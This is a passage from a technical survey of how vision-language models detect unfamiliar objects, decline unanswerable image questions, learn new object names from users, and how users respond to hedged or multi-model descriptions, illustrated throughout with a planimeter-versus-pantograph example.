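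A larger memory creates the opposite risk, because the detector uses only the best match. Suppose each stored concept has a 1% chance of resembling a new object closely enough that the system doesn't ask for an explanation. If these chances are independent, the system would miss about 10% of new objects when it stores ten concepts and 87% when it stores 200. Mouchon's tests used at most fifty facts, so they don't show whether the cut-offs would still work with a much larger memory.

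### Using an outside signal without a strict gate

An outside detector can also inform the model's decision without making it. *CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) uses Structure-CLIP, a version of CLIP that is better at telling apart sentences with similar structures, to embed the picture and the question. It multiplies the two embeddings number by number and keeps the whole list of products instead of adding them up to get the usual similarity score. A small trained layer turns the list into one additional embedding, which the language model receives along with the picture and the question. Training teaches the model to reply "I cannot answer" when the question is unanswerable.

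The researchers tested this on MM-UPD, the multiple-choice test with missing or unsuitable options and mismatched pictures. Each unanswerable question is paired with an answerable one. A model gets credit only if it responds correctly for every rotation of the options. The table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5 7B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small matrices added to the model's layers.

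| Version | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Both questions in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 67.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Instructed to decline when appropriate | 65.9 | 43.6 | 31.4 |
| Strict gate | 35.2 | 84.7 | 25.3 |
| LoRA training | 62.6 | 76.7 | 50.3 |
| CLIP-UP, additional embedding only | 59.7 | 80.3 | 51.2 |
| CLIP-UP with LoRA | 60.7 | 83.3 | 53.1 |

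The strict gate used a simple classifier on the same lists of numbers and blocked the model whenever it predicted that a question was unanswerable, which removed almost half of the right answers. The scoring rule exaggerates this loss somewhat because a question has to get through in all four rotations. A gate that wrongly blocked 17.5% of attempts, independently in each rotation, would let only 46% of questions through all four times, which is about what the researchers measured. Even so, the same information was much more useful as an input to the model than as a way to block its answers.

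Much of CLIP-UP's improvement came from teaching the model to decline rather than from the detector. The embedding-only version got both questions right in 51.2% of pairs with the detector's real output, and still did so in 45.3% when Vardi and colleagues replaced that output with a constant signal. With ordinary CLIP in place of Structure-CLIP, the figure fell to 39.0%, so a poorly suited detector gave worse results than a constant signal.

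A stronger model, InternVL3-8B, lost less accuracy on answerable questions. Its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 85.8% with CLIP-UP and LoRA, and to 86.3% with LoRA alone. CLIP-UP got both questions right in 79.2% of pairs, compared with 71.6% for LoRA.

Questions without answer options were harder. On one such test, the embedding-only version cut LLaVA's accuracy on answerable questions from 68.4% to 39.7%. Adding LoRA raised it to 57.6%, about the same as LoRA without the detector.

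CLIP-UP is unlikely to help with the planimeter. Vardi and colleagues designed it for flawed questions, not gaps in the model's knowledge, and don't expect it to help with general questions such as "What is in this image?" Almost any picture fits that question, so there is no mismatch to detect.

### Adding alternatives from the model itself

Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, improved detection of new categories without an outside detector. They gave models a picture and a list of 200 categories, and asked for a confidence score for each category and for "none of these classes". Models often assigned new objects to a category on the list. In the improved version, the model first suggests 20 categories that resemble the picture and 20 that don't. The system adds these to the list and prompts the model again. In one example, the model had labelled a picture of a doughnut as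 a bagel, which was on the original list. With the suggestions added, it chose one of them, "chocolate dipped donut".

The researchers tested this on 4,170 pictures, 400 of them from the listed categories. Each cell gives the result before and after they added the suggestions.

| Model | Accuracy on listed categories | AUROC for new categories | Replies in a usable format |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 91.2% → 93.5% | 0.631 → 0.932 | 61.0% → 86.1% |
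| InternVL2-76B | 89.1% → 90.9% | 0.753 → 0.906 | 97.3% → 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% → 91.6% | 0.899 → 0.946 | 87.6% → 79.6% |

Accuracy rose by one or two points, but it covers only usable replies, and GPT-4o produced fewer of those after the change.

In this test, an object is "new" if it is missing from the list, even if the model can recognize it. The method worked for the doughnut because the model could recognize doughnuts. Given a picture of a planimeter, the model might suggest "pantograph" and then choose it. The test would count the picture as correctly detected, although the user would get the wrong name.

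### A gate and a trained model on the same questions

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, directly compared gates with training. They paired each question in turn with its own picture, a blank picture, a wrong picture from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong picture from a different field. The model was supposed to answer only when the question came with its own picture.

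The TIDE training method has two stages. The first trains the projection between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its own picture. The second uses supervised fine-tuning on all four versions of each question, with a refusal as the target when the picture is blank or wrong.

One gate used SigLIP to compare the question with the picture and blocked the answer if they matched poorly. Another used a probe on the model's hidden states. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 questions. The last column shows the share of right answers that would remain if the model declined the same number of questions at random.

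| Version | Unsupported answers to blank or wrong pictures | Declined with the right picture | Right answers with the right picture | Expected from random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 44.7 | 1.6 | 55.2 | – |
| SigLIP gate | 6.0 | 25.8 | 38.4 | 41.0 |
| Probe gate | 5.4 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 34.1 |
| TIDE | 6.0 | 29.2 | 45.4 | 39.1 |

The gates prevented unsupported answers about as well as training did, but they kept fewer right answers. The SigLIP gate did slightly worse than refusing at random. This is plausible because the gate measures whether the question fits the picture, which is a weak guide to whether the model can answer it. The probe declined more questions than the SigLIP gate but kept more right answers, so a larger share of its refusals were on questions the model would have got wrong.

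Some of TIDE's advantage may come from more accurate answers rather than better refusals. Fine-tuning on the right pictures alone, with no refusals, also made the model more accurate. A gate can't improve answers in this way because it can only remove them.

Ahmed and colleagues also added the SigLIP gate to other models. At the same rate of mistaken refusals, TIDE left fewer unsupported answers than the gate in 9 of 13 comparisons, and the gate left fewer in one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was a favourable case for a gate because it gave the fewest unsupported answers before training, and a gate does not correct the model's answers to the questions it lets through.

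These tests cover missing or mismatched pictures. A clear photograph of a planimeter fits the question "What instrument is this?", so the SigLIP gate would probably let the model answer. Mouchon's gate instead compares the object with a memory, so it can flag the planimeter but is also prone to the hammer problem.

### Cost and inspection

A gate avoids retraining the main model but adds work to every request. Mouchon's system needs about 20 GB of memory with Qwen and 30 GB with Gemma, including the additional encoders. It influences the main model only through the prompt, so the same design could work with a closed model. Reflexive Guidance also works with closed models, but it needs two requests per picture and a longer list of categories.

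The embedding-only version of CLIP-UP took 23 minutes to train on multiple-choice questions, using 699 pairs of questions and two graphics cards. It increased the time per token by 16%, although shorter replies reduced the total time in one test. The version with LoRA increased the time per token by 66%. Both versions need access to the model's internals. TIDE used 12,000 training examples, but the trained model needs no separate detector.

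Mouchon's gate is also the easiest to inspect. A developer can look up the stored concept that matched, the novelty score and the explanation in the prompt, then delete a bad entry. The embeddings don't show why two pictures received a high similarity score, but the developer can see which pair caused the mistake. A trained model leaves no comparable record, and the reasons it gives for refusing can be unreliable, as Suresh and colleagues found.

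### Choosing the cut-off

Developers can adjust a gate without retraining anything. Ahmed and colleagues calibrated another gate to pass 95% of questions with the right picture. On the test data, it blocked 3.8% to 7.1% of them, close to the intended 5%. But the cut-off was lenient enough that 15% to 45% of the blank and wrong pictures, depending on the model, still led to unsupported answers.

Training gave less predictable results. Four runs of TIDE on the same model, differing only in their random seeds, wrongly declined to answer between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions paired with the right picture. Trained models can also be adjusted. The researchers reduced mistaken refusals in one run from 29.2% to 10.0% by making the first token of a refusal less likely, but unsupported answers rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

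CLIP-UP has a similar control that mixes random noise into the additional embedding, but small changes in the amount of noise can greatly affect how often the model declines. LLaVA declined 4.5% of unanswerable questions with 50% noise, 38.2% with 40% noise, and 69.1% with 30% noise.

A better AUROC doesn't guarantee better results at a particular cut-off. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of listed pictures, Reflexive Guidance increased the share of new pictures that GPT-4o accepted as listed from 19.3% to 25.7%. At 90%, it reduced that share from 15.6% to 4.0%. The researchers attribute the increase at 95% to a small group of listed pictures with ambiguous or inaccurate labels. Mouchon reports no such error rates for the cut-offs of 0.35 and 0.65.

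Look-alikes are difficult for any single cut-off. Suppose a user has taught Mouchon's system about a planimeter and then uploads a pantograph that matches it at 0.92. The simplified formula gives a novelty of 0.29, so the system would call the pantograph a planimeter without hedging. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reports that many methods with a single cut-off confidently accept such objects, and that a stronger encoder can make the problem worse. Its alternative method checks whether there is enough evidence for the specific category the classifier predicted. It could, for example, require a closer match for planimeters, which look much alike, than for mugs. In tests on images of birds, aircraft and other subjects, the method substantially reduced confident mistakes while rejecting the same share of known items.

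Another option is to use similarity only to find candidates. The assistant in Hong, Lang and colleagues (2026), *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization*, stores several observations of each object and gives recent ones more weight:

score = Σ wⱼ sⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(−λ × ageⱼ / N)

Here sⱼ is the similarity of the new input to observation j, N is the number of observations of that object, and λ sets how quickly older observations lose weight. The vision-language model is then given the best candidates and decides whether the object is one of them or new. This avoids a fixed cut-off but relies again on the model's judgement, which Mouchon's design was meant to bypass.

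According to Hong and colleagues, an assistant that mistakes a new object for a stored one adds false facts to the stored object's record, while mistaking a stored object for a new one splits its facts between two records. Their system periodically looks for similar records to merge.

### Failures on different inputs

Both outside signals and training can fail when questions become unanswerable in a new way. Vardi and colleagues tested their models on questions that other researchers had made unanswerable by slightly changing their wording. InternVL3-8B with CLIP-UP and LoRA declined 5.2% of them, compared with 90.9% on MM-UPD. With LoRA alone, it declined 1.2%, compared with 82.1% on MM-UPD. The embedding-only version declined the most reworded questions, at 27.2%.

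Ahmed and colleagues found a similar limit in training. A model trained on correct and blank pictures stopped giving unsupported answers for blank pictures but still gave them for 91.6% of wrong ones. Training on all four versions carried over well to new subjects. When the researchers left one subject at a time out of training, the rate of unsupported answers on the omitted subjects averaged 9.0%, versus 8.5% when training covered every subject.

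As the researchers blurred the right pictures, the share that TIDE declined rose from 29.2% to 63.0%. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because blur can remove the evidence needed to answer. Mouchon did not test the picture detector under changes in image quality. Blur or unusual lighting could make a planimeter the system had already been taught look new, and the system would ask for an explanation it already had. The user could fix this by explaining the new photograph, which would add another example to the memory, whereas a trained model would need another round of training.

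## Experiments on learning an object from a person's explanation

When a user tells a model that an instrument is a planimeter, the user gains nothing immediately, because they already knew the name. The exchange is useful only if the model does better the next time it sees one. It has to attach the name to the right features, recognize the object in a different photograph, and avoid applying the name to look-alikes such as pantographs. In the theory section's example, asking earned 0.3 points on average. If the model can't use the name it is given, asking earns only the −0.1 penalty for interrupting the user, which is worse than declining.

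### Asking about the right object

In ClearVQA and AQuA, the model asks which object the user means. When the model asks for an explanation, the user has to work out which object the model means. Uehara, Tejero-De-Pablos and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Question Generation for Class Acquisition of Unknown Objects*, built an early system for asking such questions. It worked in five stages:

1. An algorithm marked regions of the picture that might contain objects, without needing to know what they were.
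2. A classifier trained on 1,000 categories gave each region a set of probabilities. If these were spread widely, so that their entropy was high, the system treated the object as unknown.
3. The system chose the unknown object that stood out most in the picture.
4. It took the classifier's top two guesses and looked up the narrowest category that included both.
5. A small language network wrote a question containing the name of that category.

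For a picture of a teddy bear beside a dog, a suitable question is "What is the stuffed toy sitting next to the dog?" The user might not know which object "What is this?" refers to, and a question about the toy's location would not get its name.

Crowd workers answered the questions and rated whether each question and answer concerned the chosen object. In 61 of 300 cases, the system got a relevant answer naming something outside the classifier's categories, compared with 46 and 45 for two simpler question generators. For one picture, using the classifier's top three guesses instead of its top two changed the category word in the question from "camera" to "equipment", and the question no longer related to the object. The researchers left learning from the answers for future work.

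Yang, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Curiosity*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to ask better questions. The agent filled in question templates about simple scenes, and a simulated teacher either answered or reported that the question was ambiguous or invalid. "What is the color of the sphere?" is ambiguous if the scene contains two spheres and invalid if it contains none. The reward for each question was

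reward = match with the true scene after the answer − match before it

The agent therefore received no reward for asking about something it already had right. It could also use one answer to ask the next question. For example, after learning that the leftmost object was red, it could ask about the object beside "the red object". The trained agent learned to recognize new things faster than agents that chose questions by fixed rules.

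### What one example leaves open

Even a clear answer to a clear question can be ambiguous. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined hearing the unknown word "gavagai" when a rabbit was present. The word might refer to the rabbit, part of it, or something else about the scene. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) bases a test of vision-language models on this problem.

They treat a picture as a set of visual attributes and a concept as the attributes that an object must have. After one positive example with attributes V⁺, any non-empty part of V⁺ could define the concept. A negative example rules out every definition that it satisfies in full:

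remaining definitions = { h ⊆ V⁺ : h ≠ ∅, and h ⊈ V⁻ for every negative example }

Suppose a user shows a model a brass object with hinged arms and a graduated wheel and calls it a planimeter. The definition could require any one of these three attributes, any pair, or all three, which makes seven possible definitions. The user then says that a brass pantograph, which has hinged arms but no graduated wheel, is not a planimeter. This rules out "brass", "arms" and "brass with arms". The other four definitions all require the wheel, so the model can reject any object without one. It still can't tell whether a steel object with hinged arms and a graduated wheel is a planimeter, because two of the four definitions require brass.

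This gives a way to measure how informative a question is. If the four definitions are equally likely, the answer to "Would a steel one also be a planimeter?" provides one bit of information, because it is yes under two definitions and no under the other two. The answer to "Is a brass ruler a planimeter?" provides none, because it is no under all four.

### Tests with one positive and a few negatives

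The synthetic part of the benchmark contains generated pictures of animals with unusual surfaces, such as a horse with sheep's wool and tiger stripes. Suppose this horse is the positive example and a dog with the same wool and stripes is the negative example. If only one attribute matters, it must be the shape. The model should accept a horse with snake scales and leopard spots, and reject a pig with wool and cow patches. There are 1,809 items, each with one positive example, one to five negatives and eight pictures to classify.

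The second part uses 297 species, nearly all animals, that biologists have described since 2025. Each item has one picture of the new species and three of its relatives. In one item, the new species has a barbel, a whisker-like organ near the mouth, that its relatives lack. The model has to detect the barbel and look for it in other pictures. The newest models may have been trained on pictures of some of these species, but the task never requires them to name one.

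The table gives balanced accuracy (%), the average of accuracy on pictures that match the concept and accuracy on those that don't. Guessing scores 50. "Labels only" means the prompt only marked the examples as positive or negative. "With a hint" means the model was also told that exactly one of shape, texture and pattern mattered. SigLIP and BioCLIP 2 are image encoders that take no prompt. For them, a picture counts as a match if it resembles the positive example more than it resembles the negatives on average.

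| Model | Synthetic, labels only | Synthetic, with a hint | New species, relatives from the same genus | New species, average of five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 71.4 | 88.6 | 75.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.8 | 90.4 | 76.2 | 85.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5 | 67.1 | 72.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.1 | 65.9 | 72.2 | 85.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 58.4 | 61.7 | 73.4 | 84.7 |
| SigLIP | 61.5 | – | 68.4 | 73.6 |
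| BioCLIP 2 | – | – | 68.2 | 78.4 |

The two closed models did far better than the open ones on synthetic animals, but only slightly better on real species. With labels only, three large open models scored below SigLIP, which just compares pictures.

The labels-only scores somewhat understate the models' ability. Without the hint, a model could reasonably conclude that the concept required both the horse's shape and its wool. It would then reject every matching picture and score 50. Ogata and colleagues show that this interpretation doesn't fully explain the scores of two of the open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-VL-32B, because both improved when the prompt named the three kinds of attribute but still allowed combinations of them.

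The researchers also replaced the pictures with correct written descriptions, to see whether the models had misread the pictures or drawn the wrong conclusion. InternVL3.5-38B's score rose to 95.9%, so its main problem was misreading the pictures. Qwen3-VL-32B reached only 77.7%, so it often failed to work out the rule even with correct descriptions. When the researchers also supplied the rule, both models scored 100%.

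Some models also did worse when they had to combine several pieces of evidence. Gemma 4 31B scored 71.1% when a single negative example ruled out both irrelevant attributes, but 62.1% when it had to combine two negative examples. Gemini 4 Argon's two scores were almost equal.

Splitting the task into separate requests helped on synthetic animals. The model proposed rules, checked each one against the examples, and then applied the best one. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 55.1% to 69.3% without the hint. But on new species with relatives from the same genus, its score rose only from 72.2% to 72.3%. Checking rules can't help if the model never notices the feature that separates two similar species. A model could have the same difficulty telling a planimeter from a pantograph if the wheel is small in the photograph.

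### Learning from a general statement

A person can also point out the feature in words. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2023), in *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations*, built a learner for a simulated tabletop, intended for use in a restaurant robot. If the learner mistakes a burgundy glass for a brandy glass, the teacher corrects it, and the learner asks, "How are brandy glasses and burgundy glasses different?" The teacher replies, "Brandy glasses have short stems."

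The teacher states directly that brandy glasses have short stems. The learner can infer that burgundy glasses don't, because otherwise the statement wouldn't answer the question. It can also infer that the two types are probably alike in other ways, so if one type is known to have a wide bowl, the learner can provisionally assume the other does too.

The learner combines these rules with what it sees. In one worked example, it assigns a probability of 0.61 to a glass being a brandy glass and 0.62 to it being a burgundy glass. (These don't have to sum to one because the learner estimates each separately.) It also assigns a probability of 0.90 to the glass having a short stem. Adding the rule about brandy glasses raises the brandy probability to 0.91 and leaves the burgundy probability at 0.62.

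In Park and colleagues' proof-of-concept experiments, learners that used both the statements and what they implied needed less data than learners that received only labelled examples. However, the simulated teacher listed every difference between the glasses. A real user might mention only the first difference that came to mind, and the learner would then wrongly treat the objects as otherwise alike. A user may also be able to name a planimeter without knowing how it differs from a pantograph.

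### How far models extend a new name

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested how models apply a new name after seeing one example. Their dataset has 19,176 generated images based on 90 concepts:

- 30 are familiar things, such as a chair.
- 30 are combinations, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster.
- 30 are invented objects that resemble nothing real.

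Each concept has an invented name. The chair, for example, is called a "blomwich". Each base image has altered versions, made by changing one property up to 20 times in a row. Some changes affect only the surface, such as colour or texture. Others add or remove parts, or deform the shape.

In the naming test, a model sees the chair with a caption calling it a blomwich, mixed in with four captioned pictures of similar-looking things. It then sees an altered chair and has to complete the caption. The researchers tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B, Molmo2 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older than the closed models in the Gavagai test.

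All five models used the new names least for familiar things and most for invented objects. GPT-4o mini preferred ordinary names particularly strongly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used the new names most often. Preferring "chair" to "blomwich" isn't clearly a mistake, since the object is a chair. But the same tendency could be harmful when a user corrects an error, such as mistaking a planimeter for a pantograph, because the model again has a competing name for the object. Mouchon had to add a rule to make a model accept what users taught it.

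In a second test, the model saw only the original and the altered version. It rated whether both could have the new name, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Thirty people rated 800 of the pairs the same way, with three ratings per pair.

People and models both lowered their ratings most when parts were added or missing, and much less when colours or textures changed. The rank correlation between their ratings ranged from 0.74 for Idefics3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini. But the models extended the name to changed objects much more readily. After ten rounds of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

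The gap also depended on how familiar the object was. By the last round of changes, people rated invented objects about two points lower than familiar ones, whereas the models rated all kinds of object about the same. Unlike the models, people were therefore more cautious about extending a name they had just learned for a strange object.

A lower rating from people doesn't prove that the name is wrong, because nobody has decided how many parts a blomwich can lose. Some of the images are also faulty. Tür and colleagues checked 100 alterations and found that 18 had failed or had also changed something else.

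A clearer test on Qwen2-VL used 1,000 pairs of completely different objects. The model's most common rating was 3, but in 30% of cases it gave a 6, which meant that both objects could have the name. In most of these cases, the second picture showed an invented object. The human participants also saw some unrelated pairs as attention checks, and none of them failed a check. A developer could try to correct for overly high ratings by requiring at least a 6 before the model uses a name, but 30% of the unrelated pairs would still have met that threshold with Qwen2-VL.

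A model's ratings also do not fully predict what it will call an object. The correlation between the ratings and use of the new name was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.29 for GPT-4o mini.

### Keeping the new name

Both of these benchmarks put the examples in the prompt, so the model kept nothing for later conversations. MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, both from 2024, make a concept last by storing it in the model. They learn the concept, such as the user's dog, from a few pictures. Yo'LLaVA does this partly by adding to the model's vocabulary. The developer has to repeat the process for every new concept.

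In *Stop Mixing Things Up! BISCUIT Teaches Vision-Language Models to Learn New Concepts*, Bao, Cheng and colleagues instead train a model once to read new names from a picture. The user places a chart of labelled faces, animals or symbols next to the photograph. In one example, the researchers renamed a television character called Caroline as "Tom" in the chart and asked who was in the scene. The ordinary model named two other people, while the trained model correctly answered "Max and Tom".

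The training has two stages. The first adds a second image stream that contains only the outlines of objects, and merges it with the features from the original encoder, which stays frozen. The second resembles DPO, in that it makes an answer with the right names more likely than a vague or wrong one. The two stages use about 70,000 examples in total, but afterwards, adding a new concept requires only its entry in the chart.

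GPT-4o rated the replies on a benchmark that the researchers built for this task. Across 11 overlapping groups of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 61.5 out of 100 before training, 72.7 with BISCUIT, 68.0 with MyVLM and 65.2 with Yo'LLaVA. GPT-4o scored 87.1 without this training, so a stronger model may need less help to use a chart, although GPT-4o was also the judge.

The models lost some of their existing abilities when they learned new concepts. On unrelated benchmarks, the 7B model kept 94.1% of its original performance after BISCUIT training and the 3B model kept 85.3%. With the best of the four rival methods, which included MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, they kept 91.1% and 81.2% respectively. Bao and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, which is reasonable for the larger model but less so for the smaller one.

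BISCUIT doesn't store anything between conversations either, so the user must supply the chart each time. Mouchon's system does store explanations and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so teaching it a concept can't weaken the model's other skills. No category in the BISCUIT benchmark measures whether a model avoids naming someone who isn't on the chart. The equivalent test for a model newly taught to recognize a planimeter would be to show it a pantograph and check that it doesn't call it a planimeter.

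### The next photograph

Before anyone explains the planimeter, a well-behaved model asks about both the planimeter and the pantograph. Once it has learned the word "planimeter", it may use that name for the pantograph too, as in the earlier example with Mouchon's system. It then gives a confident wrong answer about the pantograph, where before the explanation it correctly asked.

Under the payoffs in the theory section, the new name must be right more than 86% of the time for using it without a hedge to be better than asking again.

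Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% on new species when the alternatives came from the same genus. If the taught object and its look-alikes turned up equally often, and the model made mistakes equally often on both, about 76% of its uses of the new name would be right. A plain answer would then score −0.19 points on average, so the model would have done better to keep asking as if it had learned nothing.

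Under the same assumptions, a hedge would be worth about 0.295, almost as much as asking, which is worth 0.3. The model could combine the two by saying, "This looks like the planimeter you showed me. Is it one?" If the user knows the answer, the model gets either a second positive example or its first negative one.

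## Studies of users and of deployed systems

A reply such as "This looks like the planimeter you showed me. Is it one?" helps only if the user notices the doubt and checks before saying yes. Most experiments on the wording of hedges have used text, while experiments with images have dealt more with explanations, confidence scores and conflicting descriptions.

### How the wording of a hedge changes reliance

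*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a language model's answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. The answers were not about pictures.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
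| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the gap between 4% and 52% is far too large for that. A developer who trains a model to hedge therefore has to choose which phrase it uses as well as when it hedges.

A hedge isn't worthwhile just because users rely on it less than on a plain answer. Suppose half of users act on a hedged name and the other half ignore it, whether or not it is right. The average result is then halfway between those of a plain answer and a refusal, so one of those two would have been at least as good. A hedge can beat both only if people who doubt the name check it, such as by searching for pictures of pantographs.

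In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, again without pictures, and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. In two of the groups, half of the engine's answers contained a hedge.

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") made participants less confident in the engine, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy appeared to come from participants accepting fewer of the engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

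The researchers had put hedges on both right and wrong answers, so a hedge gave no clue to which answers were wrong. The hedging probably helped because the engine was right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, which is no better than guessing, so almost any other source was an improvement. If the engine had been right nine times in ten, the same hedges could have made people less accurate.

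More detailed warnings don't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions of a similar kind, with answers from GPT-4o mini that were wrong half the time. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays:

- a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer
- a diagram with a separate figure for each step in the reasoning
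- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The bar and the diagram didn't increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did fewer web searches and followed fewer links, as if it were a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

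The displays differed in the source of their numbers as well as in their level of detail. The bar and the diagram used figures that the model generated as text, while the shading used token probabilities, averaged over the parts of each word. In the earlier three-token example of "pantograph", the shading would show an uncertainty of only 27%, even though the first token had a low probability. The experiment didn't test whether people would respond the same way to shading based on better estimates.

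### Explanations and scores for answers about pictures

An explanation can make a faulty system look better than it is, even to users who can see the picture and check some answers directly. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) recruited 160 people to rate answers to questions about pictures. Half saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the systems' explanations.

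For some items, the researchers gave the system a black-and-white version of a picture that participants saw in colour, and they chose items where this led to a wrong answer. One system answered "fall" to a question about the season and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although it had seen no colours. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings of the systems' competence on these items ranged from 1.60 to 1.91 without explanations and from 1.88 to 2.21 with them. Participants who saw explanations also gave higher ratings for recognizing colours, the one ability that the researchers had removed.

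The systems were small and specialised, and they predate current vision-language models. The ratings also stayed low because participants could see that the answers were wrong. Someone who asks what a planimeter is cannot see that "pantograph" is wrong, and a true explanation, such as "because it has two hinged arms and a pointer", would make the wrong name more believable.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tried to warn people about such explanations by scoring them in two ways. The first score, visual fidelity, is the share of details in the explanation that a second model confirms when it looks at the picture. The second, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives:

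contrastiveness = P(explanation supports the chosen answer) / sum of P(explanation supports each possible answer)

The program first hides the answers' names in the explanation, so that repeating the name doesn't raise the score. For the planimeter, the second model would confirm the hinged arms and the pointer, giving a fidelity of 1.0. But those details fit other instruments too. If the support is 0.6 for a pantograph, 0.6 for a planimeter and 0.3 for a drawing compass, the contrastiveness is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The product of the two scores is also 0.4, so the user can see that the explanation doesn't settle the name. The method works only if the list includes good alternatives. For questions without answer options, the researchers had a language model write the alternatives.

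They then asked people to judge whether a model's answers were right without showing them the pictures. Each version of the test had 30 participants and 300 judgements per dataset. On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs, the results with the product score were better than with the explanation alone:

- Accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points.
- The rate of believing wrong answers fell by 15.4 points.
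- The rate of rejecting right answers fell by 5.3 points.

The values of the scores seem to have caused the improvement. People did about equally well when the researchers relabelled a score as plain "AI confidence", and random scores did not help as much as real ones. Across several kinds of score, better calibration was associated with better decisions.

These figures leave out everyone who answered "unsure", so they are a little like accuracy reported without coverage. A score could raise accuracy by leading people to skip the hard cases. The participants were also online workers who weren't shown the picture. They had no experience of relying on such descriptions every day, and no other way to examine the object.

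### Blind and low-vision users

Blind people were among the first to ask computers and remote helpers about their photographs. For *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), Gurari, Li and colleagues collected more than 31,000 of their spoken questions, each about a picture they had taken with a phone. Annotators judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable from the picture. A blind user can't easily tell when a label is out of frame, so a system for these users must routinely handle questions that the picture can't answer.

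Current vision-language models describe such pictures fluently, which makes their mistakes harder to notice. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) lists several ways blind and low-vision people check a description. They retake the photograph, run it through a second app, use touch or other senses, or ask a sighted person. All of these take time, and a sighted person isn't always available.

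The researchers built a tool that does the second of these automatically. It prompts GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for three descriptions each of a picture, then combines the nine. The tool produces a single text that keeps the alternatives, such as "a marble or glass or wood top", and a short summary of where the models' descriptions agree, where they conflict, and which details come from only one model.

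Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested it on nine pictures, including a medicine bottle, a map and a chart. For each picture, they had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable. They received a single description for three pictures, a plain list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined versions for the rest.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined versions |
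|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or unverifiable claims flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined versions as with a single description. They also seem to have flagged more accurately, because about one in nine of their flags were on sound claims with the combined versions, compared with one in five with a single description. However, nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more mistakes to find. Chen and colleagues counted the mistakes people found, not the share of all mistakes, so the ratio of 4.9 overstates how much more alert people became.

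The researchers also picked only difficult pictures. Lower reliability ratings are welcome when the descriptions contain errors, but without easy pictures the study could not check whether people would start to doubt good descriptions too. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

When people had only one description, they judged its reliability by its style. They flagged 24 claims, 13 because the description lacked detail and five because of tentative wording. One participant considered a description of a chart very reliable because it never used words like "perhaps", although the descriptions of that chart were among those with the most factual errors. Another became suspicious when a description said that an object "appears to be" a baseball card and then confidently named the team.

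These reactions matter for two of the responses in the planimeter example. A user may take "some kind of drafting instrument" as a sign of a poor description, even though the phrase is correct. If a model hedges about the name but not the other details, the user may wonder why, or may trust those details too much.

Most participants liked the additional information, and 11 of the 15 ranked the short summary first. But 13 found the plain list too much to take in, because a screen reader reads text in sequence and listeners have to remember each version to compare them. A hedge that lists five possible instruments would cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

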